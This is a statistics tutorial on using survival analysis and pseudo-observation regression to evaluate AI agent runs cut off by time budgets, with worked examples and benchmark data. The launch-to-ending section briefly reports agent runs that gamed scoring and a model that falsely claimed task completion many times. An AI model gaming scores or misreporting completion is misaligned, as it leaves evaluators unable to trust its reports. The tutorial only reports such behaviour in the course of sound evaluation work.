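# Pseudo-observation regression for AI agent runs cut off by a time budget

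## AI agent runs, time limits and right-censoring

Pseudo-observation regression is a method from medical statistics for analysing how long something takes when some cases were not followed to the end. For example, a hospital may follow cancer patients for five years to learn which treatments lower the chance of relapse within three years. Some patients move away after two years without having relapsed, so their outcome at three years is unknown. The method assigns a number to every patient, including those who left, and the analyst can then use these numbers as the outcome in an ordinary regression on age, treatment or any other recorded variable.

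Evaluations of AI agents produce the same kind of data. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. An evaluator gives the agent a long task, sets a limit on time or computation, and stops the agent if it reaches the limit before finishing. If the evaluator stops a run after three hours, they know that three hours were not enough, but not whether four would have been. This missing information makes it harder to tell whether bigger models, or models with a reasoning mode switched on, are more likely to finish by a given time.

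### From launch to ending

A run is one attempt at one task by an agent configuration, which is a model together with the software, prompt and settings it runs under. The software, which evaluators call a scaffold or harness, gives the model the task, then repeatedly executes the command the model writes and returns the output. Each repetition is a step.

For the process at full scale there is a good description in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from an organisation that evaluates AI systems. After some trial work on a small set of tasks, METR launches six independent runs of every test task, about a thousand in all. In each one the agent works through many steps "up to a token and time limit", tokens being the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers then look for runs that gamed the scoring, and check whether the model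 had enough tokens. (METR's well-known "time horizon" is a different quantity from the times in what follows. It grades a task by how long a human expert needs for it, and METR does not report how long the agents themselves take, because that varies so much with the company hosting the model and with the setup.)

How a run can end depends on the harness. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets 26 engineering tasks, allows 4 to 18 hours for each, and lets the agent decide when its work is ready. Of its 2,912 runs, 91% ended with the agent's final submission. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 77 command-line tasks, instead has a program check every claim of completion, and the run resumes if the claim is false. On tasks it never solved, the model GPT-6-astra claimed completion 24 times on average. Runs can also break, for instance when the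 model writes something the harness cannot parse.

A run's budget is the limit, in hours, steps or tokens, at which the evaluator stops it. Li and colleagues allowed three hours, and about 800 of their 1,145 runs used all of it without finding a solution. In OWE-Bench, at most 9% of runs reached the limit, so the share of unfinished runs can vary widely. Three hours was not clearly generous, since 42% of the solutions arrived after the first hour. With a one-hour limit, the model Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth of fifteen instead of fourth.

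*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) limits agents by steps instead of time. Its 108 desktop workflows take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and agents were run with budgets of 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed roughly 14% of tasks under each budget, which suggests that more steps would have helped it little. Time budgets have become long. Terminal-Bench, another collection of command-line tasks, now has a uniform eight-hour limit, according to *Science Prediction Universe* (2026).

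Any statement about finishing "by time $t$" needs a unit, because the choice of unit affects which agent a budget puts at a disadvantage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists loop iterations, tool calls, tokens and clock time among the ways to measure the length of a run, and concludes that no single step count defines a long task. In the timings that Li and colleagues collected, Hunyuan hy4 took 141 seconds per step and MiniMax M3 took 23, so three hours amount to about 77 steps for hy4 and about 470 for M3. Yet hy4 needed a median of only 58 steps for the tasks it solved. A budget in hours stops hy4 early in its work, whereas a budget in steps would put M3 at a disadvantage. The examples below use hours.

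### Completion time and censoring time

Every run has a completion time $T$ and a censoring time $C$. $T$ is how long the run would take to end if nothing stopped it. $C$ is when observation stops, or would have stopped if the run had not ended first. $C$ is usually the time budget, but a power cut in the data centre could also set it.

The evaluator sees whichever comes first, and knows which one it was. So the record of a run consists of a time and a yes-or-no mark:

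$$\tilde T=\min(T,C),\qquad \Delta=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } T\le C\\ 0 & \text{if } T>C.\end{cases}$$

The event indicator $\Delta$ is 1 if a run ends by itself and 0 if the evaluator stops it. Under a ten-hour budget, a run that ends by itself after two hours has $\tilde T=2$ and $\Delta=1$. A run still going when the evaluator stops it at ten hours has $\tilde T=10$ and $\Delta=0$. This run is right-censored, meaning we know only that its completion time lies to the right of ten on the time axis. A run that finishes exactly at the limit also has $\tilde T=10$, but its $\Delta$ is 1.

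*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses the same pair for agents, with time counted in interactions. It defines $T$ more narrowly, as the time to verified success, and sets it to infinity if the agent never succeeds. $T$ can be infinite here too, because an agent stuck in a loop would never stop by itself. This causes no problem when estimating whether a run has finished by eight hours, since a run that never ends and one that ends in the ninth hour both count as unfinished. For now, $T$ here covers both right and wrong answers. A wrong submission is a competing event, meaning an ending that rules out the correct one, and needs separate handling.

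Agent data have one advantage over medical data, which is that the evaluator sets the time budget and so generally knows $C$ even for an agent that finished early. In a medical study, nobody knows when a patient who relapsed in year one would have left the study. Evaluators can also observe $T$ itself if they remove the time limits. *AgentTime* (2026) does this for 222 tasks from existing benchmarks, so that the agent alone decides when it is done.

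### Three treatments of an unfinished run

Suppose the evaluator stopped a run after five hours, and someone asks what share of runs finish within eight.

Benchmarks mostly count such a run as a failure. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), for example, every coding agent gets 250 steps and two hours per task, and a run over the limit is recorded as unresolved. This measures how often the agent succeeds under that budget without assuming anything about what would have happened later, which is enough for someone who plans to use the agent under the same two-hour limit. It becomes a problem when the question concerns a time after the run was stopped. Our five-hour run would then count as unfinished at eight hours, although nobody observed it for that long, so the estimated share of runs finished by eight hours can be too low but never too high. If some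 configurations had five hours and others ten, the comparison between them partly reflects the difference in budgets.

Another option is to drop the runs that were cut off. The remaining data then describe only the length and quality of runs that ended within their budgets. This is seldom what anyone wants to know, because slow runs are the most likely to be dropped. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) reports 308 runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of these, 163 ended by themselves, after 9.88 steps on average, and 145 reached the 30-step limit. The threefold difference is partly built in, since a run stopped by the limit lasts 30 steps by definition, but this is also why dropping such runs selects on run length, the quantity under study. Raghu and colleagues did exclude another 192 runs, which had ended because the agent produced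 malformed output. They reasoned that a failure caused by the agent itself is probably related to its chances of success, and so is not an outside interruption like a step limit.

The remaining treatment is to keep the run as right-censored, which counts it as unfinished for the five hours it was observed and as unknown after that. The analysis then estimates the share of runs that would have finished by eight hours if no evaluator had stopped any of them earlier. This is usually the share people want when they compare models. Of the three treatments, only this one needs an assumption about unobserved behaviour. The assumption, called independent censoring, is that the time at which a run is cut off carries no information about when or how it would have ended.

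Lotan and colleagues encountered both of the cruder errors in a related problem. Before each run, they wanted to state a number of interactions within which the agent would succeed with 90% probability, and to adjust that number according to how often earlier runs had exceeded it. Counting every stopped run as having exceeded the number makes later numbers larger than necessary. Ignoring runs that would have exceeded it if they had not been stopped makes later numbers too small, so more than one run in ten exceeds them.

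Simulations, where the true times are known, also provide evidence. *SurvFM enables tabular foundation models for right-censored survival prediction* (2026) trained prediction models on artificial data with 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the times censored. One version dropped the censored cases, one treated the stopping time as the completion time (a mistake agent evaluators can also make when they average run lengths), and one used pseudo-observations to keep the cases as censored. With no censoring, the last two were identical. At every other level, the pseudo-observation version had a lower error than the one that dropped censored cases, and its advantage over the one that treated stopping times as completion times grew with the share of censoring.

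### The Kaplan-Meier estimator on five runs

The Kaplan-Meier estimator is the standard tool for right-censored times. It estimates the share of runs still unfinished at each time, and includes each censored run in the calculation up to the time it was censored.

In an invented example, one agent makes five runs. Three finish, at 2, 4 and 7 hours. The evaluator stops the other two when their time budgets run out, one at 5 hours and the other at 10. By 8 hours, three runs have finished and the run with the 10-hour budget has not. It is unknown whether the run stopped at 5 hours would have finished by then.

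The estimator breaks the question into pieces that the data can answer. To be unfinished after eight hours, a run has to get past hour 2 without finishing, then past hour 4, then past hour 7. At each of these moments one looks only at the runs still under observation and takes the share that did not finish. The product of the shares is the estimate:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{r_j}\right)$$

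Here $t_j$ are the times at which some run finished, $d_j$ is the number that finished at $t_j$, and $r_j$ is the number still under observation just before. Between one completion time and the next, $r_j$ shrinks by the runs that finished and also by those that the evaluator stopped, a bookkeeping rule that *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* spells out for patients. For the five runs the calculation goes like this:

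| Hour | Event | Under observation just before | Factor | Share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a run finishes | 5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 4 | a run finishes | 4 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| 5 | the evaluator stops a run | 3 | none | 3/5 |
| 7 | a run finishes | 2 | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| 10 | the evaluator stops a run | 1 | none | 3/10 |

The run stopped at hour 5 doesn't change the share unfinished, but it leaves the group under observation, so the completion at hour 7 counts as one out of two runs rather than one out of three. The share unfinished is 3/10 from hour 7 to hour 10, so the estimated chance of finishing by eight hours is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

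Counting the unknown run as a failure would have given 3/5, or 0.6, and dropping both unfinished runs would have given 3/3, or 1. The estimate of 0.7 comes from reweighting the runs. Each run starts with a weight of 1/5. When the five-hour run is cut off, the estimator splits its weight equally between the two runs still going, which then carry 3/10 each. One of those finishes by eight hours, so the estimate is 1/5 + 1/5 + 3/10 = 0.7. The estimator therefore uses the runs still under observation to represent the one that was cut off. If the evaluator had stopped that run because it was visibly making no progress, they would not represent it fairly, and 0.7 would be too high.

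Five runs is also a very small sample. Greenwood's formula, the usual variance estimate for a Kaplan-Meier curve, gives a standard error of about 0.24 here. Most of that comes from hour 7, where the estimate depends on only two runs.

### Survival analysis in AI evaluation

Statisticians call these methods survival analysis because they originated in the study of death, but they apply to any event whose time can be recorded. The medical tutorial *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* includes relapse and cardiovascular events as endpoints. Computer scientists have also applied the methods to software. *Too much information* studied programs that search for solutions to logical formulas. Waiting for the programs to finish on every formula was not feasible, so the researchers used Kaplan-Meier to estimate the distribution of running times.

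Survival methods have only recently been applied to language models. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) treats the number of answers drawn from a model before an unsafe one appears as a time, which a limited sampling budget may censor. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, by Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), makes the fullest use of classical survival methods on agents. They adapted the marshmallow test of delayed gratification. At each of 20 steps, an agent either claimed a reward of 1, which ended the run, or waited. An agent that waited to the end received 2. They collected 84,540 runs from eight model families, varying whether the agents saw one another's choices, what persona the prompt gave them, and whether they had to question themselves before acting. The event was the first claim, which happened in 14,025 runs. They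 treated runs without a claim as censored at step 20.

Besides Kaplan-Meier curves they fitted a discrete-time hazard model. The hazard $h_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ claims at step $t$, given that it has not claimed before. Each agent contributes one row of data for every step it reached, and a logistic regression on these rows estimates

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)}=\alpha_t+X_i^{\top}\beta,$$

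where $\alpha_t$ is a separate baseline for every step, $X_i$ holds the model family and the experimental conditions, and $\beta$ holds their effects. A stopped run needs no special care in this scheme, because it just stops contributing rows.

The study has two limits as a precedent for long tasks. Its event is a lapse, whereas the event of interest here is completing the task. Its censoring is also mild, because an agent that reached step 20 had completed the game and collected the larger reward, so no later outcome of interest went unobserved. The hazard model describes a feature's effect on the odds of the event at each step. The probability that the event has happened by step $t$ combines all the steps up to $t$, as $1-\prod_{s\le t}(1-h_i(s))$, so a single coefficient doesn't give the feature's effect on that probability.

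Pseudo-observations let an evaluator model that chance directly in a regression, at any chosen time. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found statistical and medical papers that use them, but no study that had applied them to agent runs. One of these papers, *Estimating conditional Mann-Whitney effects using pseudo-observation-based regression* (2026), starts from the same $\min(T,C)$ and event indicator and compares how long the members of two groups last.

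## The quantity to estimate: correct completion by a stated time

The estimate of 0.7 for the five runs was the chance that a run had ended by eight hours, whether or not its answer was correct. A person choosing between agents usually wants to know how often a correct answer is ready by then.

Let $J$ record how a run ends. $J=1$ means that the agent submits a correct answer, and $J=2$ covers every other way a run can end by itself, such as a wrong answer or giving up. For one agent configuration and one target time $t$, the quantity to estimate is

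$$F_1(t)=P(T\le t,\;J=1).$$

This probability is an average over the tasks in the benchmark and over repeated runs, because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. An answer is correct if the evaluator's grader accepts it. The completion time $T$ is the time at which the run ends. If an agent has a working program after one hour and spends two more hours checking it, $T$ is three hours.

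An invented example helps distinguish correct completion by a stated time from several similar quantities. One configuration makes 100 runs, each with a two-hour budget. In the first hour, 20 runs end with a correct answer and 30 with a wrong one. In the second hour, 20 more end correctly and none end wrongly. The evaluator stops the remaining 30 at two hours.

| Quantity | Definition | By 1 hour | By 2 hours |
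|---|---|---|---|
| Correct completion by $t$ | $P(T\le t,\,J=1)$ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Stopping by $t$ | $P(T\le t)$ | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy among finished runs | $P(J=1\mid T\le t)$ | 0.40 | 0.57 |

An agent can raise its chance of stopping by submitting the first thing it produces, so that chance alone does not indicate ability. Accuracy among finished runs leaves out the 30 runs that produced nothing, so an agent that finished only the ten easiest of 100 tasks, all correctly, would score 1.00. The target is the product of the two, 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40.

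Eventual success, the chance that the agent would complete the task correctly with unlimited time, is the value that $F_1(t)$ approaches as $t$ grows. In the example, it lies between 0.40 and 0.70, depending on how many of the 30 stopped runs would have ended correctly. Narrowing that range with these data requires an assumption about what happens after two hours.

### When an unfinished run is a failure and when it is unknown

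For a single run, $Y(t)=1$ if the run has ended correctly by the target time $t$, and $Y(t)=0$ otherwise. $F_1(t)$ is the average of $Y(t)$.

The run that the evaluator stopped after five hours had not finished by then, so $Y(5)=0$, but its $Y(8)$ is unknown. A run with the same five-hour budget that submitted its answer in hour two has a known $Y(8)$, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The outcome is therefore missing only if the evaluator stopped the run before it finished and the target time is later than the stopping time.

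*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a censoring event as one that leaves later values of the outcome of interest unknown. The definition excludes reaching the planned end of a study without the event of interest, if the question concerns a time no later than that end. The completion time $T$ is still right-censored then, but an evaluator who only needs $Y(t)$ doesn't need $T$.

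If every run has a budget of at least $t$ and nothing else interrupts it, the estimate of $F_1(t)$ is the number of correct completions by $t$ divided by the number of runs. Benchmarks already score time-outs this way, and it is correct for this question. Survival methods become necessary when some budgets are shorter than $t$.

### Competing events and the Aalen-Johansen estimator

An ending counts as a competing event if it rules out correct completion, which depends on the harness. A wrong submission is a competing event in OWE-Bench, where submissions are final, but not in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the run resumes. Declaring the task impossible and exiting is also a competing event, as is breaking the run with malformed output, because in both cases the agent has ended its run without a correct answer. A power cut should count as censoring, because the run might otherwise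 have ended correctly.

After a competing event, the evaluator knows that $Y(t)$ is 0 for every later $t$. The outcome at hour eight is therefore known for a run that gives a wrong answer at hour one, but not for a run cut off at hour one.

The cumulative incidence of a kind of ending is the probability that it has happened by time $t$, allowing for the others. $F_1(t)$ is the cumulative incidence of correct completion, and $F_2(t)$ that of all other endings. If $S(t)$ is the probability that a run is still going, then

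$$F_1(t)+F_2(t)+S(t)=1.$$

To estimate $F_1(t)$ when some runs are censored, one again breaks the question into pieces. To end correctly at a given moment, a run must first still be going, and must then end correctly. The Aalen-Johansen estimator multiplies these two chances at every moment when some run ended, and adds up the products. In the notation of the Kaplan-Meier formula, and as Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, write it,

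$$\hat F_1(t)=\sum_{t_j\le t}\hat S(t_{j-1})\,\frac{d_{1j}}{r_j}.$$

Here $d_{1j}$ is the number of runs that end correctly at $t_j$, and $\hat S(t_{j-1})$ is the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share of runs still going after the previous ending time. This estimate counts both correct and incorrect endings as events.

For the 100 runs, with each hour's endings placed at the end of the hour, the first term is 1 × 20/100 = 0.20. Half the runs are then still going, so the second term is 0.50 × 20/50 = 0.20. The sum is 0.40, the same as the plain proportion, because Putter and colleagues show that without censoring the estimator reduces to the number of events of one kind divided by the whole sample.

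The formula is useful when a run is cut off early. Suppose that, of the five invented runs from before, the one that ended at hour 4 had submitted a wrong answer.

| Hour | Event | Under observation just before | Share still going just before | Added to $\hat F_1$ | Added to $\hat F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct answer | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | |
| 4 | wrong answer | 4 | 4/5 | | 1/5 |
| 5 | the evaluator stops a run | 3 | 3/5 | | |
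| 7 | correct answer | 2 | 3/5 | 3/10 | |

By eight hours the estimated chance of a correct completion is 0.5, the chance of a wrong one is 0.2, and the chance that the run is still going is 0.3. As before, the 1/5 weight of the run cut off at hour 5 is split equally between the two runs still going at that point. The run with the wrong answer keeps its weight because its outcome is known.

### What happens if wrong answers count as censored

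A tempting shortcut is to use the ordinary Kaplan-Meier estimator with correct completion as the event and to mark every wrong answer as censored. For the 100 runs this gives

$$1-\left(1-\frac{20}{100}\right)\left(1-\frac{20}{50}\right)=1-0.8\times 0.6=0.52.$$

The true figure is 0.40. In the second hour, 20 of the 50 runs under observation (40%) ended correctly. The shortcut applies that 40% to all 80 runs that had not ended correctly in the first hour, including the 30 that had already submitted wrong answers. It therefore counts 12 of those 30 wrong runs as correct.

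The error can be large in real data, and it does not cancel when one compares groups. In *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock followed 156,245 Danish patients who had had a blood clot in a vein, along with 468,740 people of similar age and sex, to estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or cardiovascular death. Counting deaths from other causes as censored gave 30.7% for the patients and 23.2% for the comparison group. The Aalen-Johansen estimates were 23.5% and 20.2%, so the gap between the groups fell from 7.5 percentage points to 3.3. Censoring inflated the patients' figure more because more of them died of other causes, 48% against 30%. A comparison between a hasty model and a careful one would be biased in the same way, with the hasty model's figure inflated more.

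The 0.52 describes only a hypothetical world in which no run can end with a wrong answer. In that world, the 30 agents that submitted wrong answers in the first hour keep working, and in the second hour they do exactly as well as the agents that really were still working. This equal success is doubtful, because agents that went wrong early may have misunderstood their tasks, and another hour might not have helped them. Depending on how many of the 30 would have answered correctly by two hours, the figure for a world without wrong submissions could be anything from 0.40 to 0.70.

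More data of the same kind would not show whether the competing times are independent. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that a model with independent times can exactly reproduce any observed pattern of endings, even if the real times are strongly related. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence. In the paper's numerical example, the formulas give a true chance of 0.67 of surviving to age 4 with only the first cause of death present, but an analyst with perfect data who assumed independence would get 0.30.

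Doctors cannot eliminate death from other causes, but evaluators can use a harness that rejects wrong answers, as Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 does. They can then run an agent in that setting and count correct completions. The result may differ from 0.52 even if the agents are identical, because an agent that learns its answer was wrong has information that the original agents lacked.

Young and colleagues also explain how the choice between the two figures affects a comparison. Suppose a reasoning mode makes an agent check its work before submitting, so that fewer runs end early with wrong answers and more reach a correct one. Comparing $F_1(t)$ with the mode on and off includes this gain and gives what they call a total effect. Comparing figures of the 0.52 kind gives a direct effect, which leaves out any gain from preventing wrong answers. Someone deciding whether to switch the mode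 on would want the total effect. Estimating it also requires weaker assumptions, since only real censoring has to be unrelated to the outcome.

### CRATER: right, wrong or unfinished

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply competing risks to language models that work under a limit. They call their method CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning). The problem has the same structure as the one for agents, although the models in their study are not agents. Each model writes a single response to a mathematics question, without tools, and time is measured in output tokens.

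The data come from ten configurations of the Qwen and Gemma model families and 2,787 questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each configuration attempted each question ten times, giving 278,700 responses. Each response had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and a program compared each final answer with the reference solution. On one question, which asks for the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$, the same model produced all three outcomes. One response reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic error, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing small primes when it reached the limit.

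Jiang and colleagues fitted their model on 1,400 questions and kept 1,387 for evaluation. The table gives the outcomes on the evaluation questions as percentages of each configuration's 13,870 responses. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of unsuccessful responses that reached the cap.

| Configuration | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Unsuccessful responses that hit the cap |
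|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2 | 25.1 | 0.7 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.9 | 21.9 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Gemma4 E4B | 82.0 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.2 | 12.8 | 2.0 | 13% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3 | 11.7 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2 | 2.1 | 9.7 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 91.6 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 82% |
| Gemma4 26B A4B | 94.7 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 68% |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 94.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 64% |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 12% |

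The weaker models fail mostly by giving a wrong answer, while the stronger ones mostly run out of tokens. Gemma4 31B is an exception. It has the highest rate of correct completion, but its responses are short and seldom reach the cap. Raising the cap could add at most 9.7 percentage points to Qwen3.5 9B's score and at most 0.2 to Qwen2.5 14B's, if neither model changed how it writes.

The same counts show that accuracy among finished responses can be misleading. Qwen3.5 9B scores 97.7% on that measure and Gemma4 31B scores 97.6%, which places Gemma4 31B fifth of the ten models. But Gemma4 31B gives a correct answer within the cap 97.3% of the time, compared with 88.2% for Qwen3.5 9B.

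CRATER models two hazards for each configuration. One is the rate at which responses still in progress end correctly, and the other is the rate at which they end wrongly. For ending type $k$, configuration $m$, and a point $s$ in the response, measured as a fraction of the cap,

$$h_k(s\mid x,m)=\exp\{x^{\top}\beta_k+\log s+\alpha_{km}(s)\}.$$

The vector $x$ holds ten numbers that summarise the question. To get them, the researchers put the text through an embedding model, which turns it into 4,096 numbers, and kept the ten combinations that best separate the benchmark's difficulty levels and subjects. The term $\alpha_{km}(s)$ is a flexible curve for each configuration and type of ending. From the two hazards the model calculates

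$$F_k(s)=\int_0^s S(u)\,h_k(u)\,du,$$

which is the continuous counterpart of the Aalen-Johansen sum.

In all ten configurations, the fitted hazard of a correct ending rises early and then declines. The hazard of a wrong ending varies more. It peaks later than the hazard of a correct ending for both Qwen2.5 models, and it stays high in long responses for both Qwen3 models. For these four models and Gemma4 31B, once a response has run long enough, it is more likely at any moment to end wrongly than correctly. The hazard of a wrong ending is low throughout for the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models and Gemma4 26B.

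Easy questions tend to finish first, so the responses still in progress are increasingly those to hard questions. The decline is therefore not evidence that the models get worse as they write. Young and colleagues warn of a related problem when comparing hazards between groups. By 3,000 tokens, a strong model and a weak one have different sets of questions left, so a difference between their hazards at that point partly reflects the difference in questions. Comparing $F_1(t)$ avoids the problem because it always includes every question.

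Jiang and colleagues tested the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which they averaged over all budgets up to the cap. Lower scores are better. On the evaluation questions, the full model scored 0.0910. It scored 0.0973 without the information about the question and 0.0939 when hazards were held constant over the response. A model with neither feature scored 0.0996, and the full model's score was about 9% lower than that. The information about the question therefore helped more than letting hazards change with length. The average scores don't show that correct answers arrived earlier than predicted on the easiest questions and later than predicted on the hardest.

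They first used the model to choose a configuration and a cap for each new question, based on the predicted chance of success and the expected number of tokens. (The expected number is the area under the curve $S$ up to the cap. Bogdanov and colleagues report the same area for their waiting game, as the average number of steps before an agent claims.) Choosing this way cut the cost by 53% compared with always using Gemma4 31B, while correct completions fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. The prices were hypothetical and rose with model size. When prices did not depend on size, the saving shrank to between 6% and 12%, and accuracy fell by more than the one percentage point the researchers had allowed. The results for smaller caps also rely on the assumption that changing the cap would not change the text before it.

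The other use was predicting the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, this chance is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. Inserting CRATER's predictions for a budget of 512 tokens gave an average of 0.901, but the observed figure was 0.514. The prediction was too high because questions differ in ways that the ten features don't capture. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 0.5, and repeated attempts don't raise it. Correcting for such differences lowered the prediction to 0.521.

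Only 3.4% of all responses reached the cap, and the study makes no predictions beyond it, so every outcome it needed was known. A plain proportion would have given $F_1(t)$ for each configuration. The model also relates that probability to the features of a question, but only indirectly. The feature that best separates difficulty levels has a coefficient of −0.674 for correct endings, which roughly halves their hazard for each standard deviation, and −0.073 for wrong ones. As in the hazard model for the waiting game, neither coefficient is the feature's effect on the probability of the event by a given time, which here depends on both hazards.

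### METR's time horizon has a different clock

The best-known measure of AI agents on long tasks also comes in hours, but they are hours of human work. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, in most cases by paying skilled people to do it and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve for each agent that relates the chance of success to this human time $h$:

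$$P(\text{success}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+(h/h_{50})^{b}}.$$

The 50% time horizon, $h_{50}$, is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is one half, and $b$ determines how steeply that chance falls around it. The calculation does not use the agent's own speed, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Two agents with the same two-hour horizon could therefore have very different values of $F_1(t)$ at 30 minutes if one works much faster than the other.

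A model with a two-hour horizon can have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By May 2026 the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models well, and METR described its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

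Because success declines with task length, one can read METR's curve as a survival curve in which the event is failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version, a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The chance of success is then $2^{-h/h_{50}}$, where $h$ is the human time and $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. One would expect this if a task were a chain of steps and failing any step meant failing the task. The model implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured these horizons as 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

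People did not fit the pattern. About half of them succeeded at 1.5-hour tasks, which under a constant hazard implies a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but the observed rate was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the implied rate as 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, whereas the constant-hazard model squares it.)

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter:

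$$P(\text{success}\mid h)=\exp\{-(\lambda h)^{\kappa}\}.$$

With $\kappa=1$ the hazard is constant, and with $\kappa$ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Larger models had a lower $\lambda$, meaning less risk overall, but $\kappa$ had no clear relation to size. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that this result had overturned the assumption of a constant hazard.

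The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a lot far from it. With a constant hazard, an agent reaches 99% reliability on tasks about 1/70 as long as its 50% horizon. With $\kappa=0.6$, the tasks must be less than 1/1,000 as long. METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve (each fits better for seven of the fourteen language models Hamilton compared), but METR's gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. There is too little data on very easy tasks to decide between them.

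In addition, the declining hazard in these fits comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, not from observing it within a run. Each of METR's runs shows whether the agent succeeded at a task of a certain length, but not how far into the task it went wrong. As Ord had already pointed out, a mixture of easier and harder tasks could produce the decline even if the hazard were constant within each task.

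## How pseudo-observations are computed and why they work

The Kaplan-Meier and Aalen-Johansen estimators give one number for a whole group of runs. A regression on model features needs an outcome for every run, but the outcome $Y(t)$ is unknown for some runs. The pseudo-observation method calculates how much each run contributed to the group's number and uses that contribution as the run's outcome.

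### From the jackknife to censored data

The calculation comes from the jackknife, a technique that recomputes an estimate many times, leaving out a different data point each time. According to *Resampling Data* (Sawyer, 2005), Quenouille invented it in 1949 to correct bias in small samples. In 1958 Tukey noticed that it also gave reasonably reliable confidence intervals for many kinds of estimates.

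Tukey's version gives each data point a number of its own. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate from all $n$ data points, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ the estimate from the $n-1$ points that remain without point $i$. The pseudo-observation for point $i$ is

$$\hat\theta_i=n\hat\theta-(n-1)\hat\theta_{-i}=\hat\theta+(n-1)(\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-i}).$$

The right-hand form is easier to interpret. It is the overall estimate plus $n-1$ times the change that including point $i$ makes to that estimate. A run that raises the estimate gets a pseudo-observation above it, and a run that lowers the estimate gets one below it.

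If the estimate is an ordinary mean of values $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the formula returns each value exactly:

$$n\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}x_j-(n-1)\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}x_j=x_i.$$

The first term is the sum of all the values and the second is the sum of all but the omitted one, so subtracting the second from the first gives the omitted value. Sawyer uses the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose mean is 2.5. Without the 1, the mean is 3, so the pseudo-observation for the 1 is 4 × 2.5 − 3 × 3 = 1.

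The share of runs finished by a given time is also a mean, with each finished run counted as 1 and each unfinished run as 0. Suppose three of five runs finish by eight hours and the other two are known to be unfinished at that point, so the share is 0.6. Without one of the finished runs, the share would be 2/4, so that run's pseudo-observation is 5 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. Without one of the unfinished runs, the share would be 3/4, so that run's pseudo-observation is 5 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.75 = 0. The calculation is unnecessary with complete data because it only returns the $Y(t)$ that the evaluator already had.

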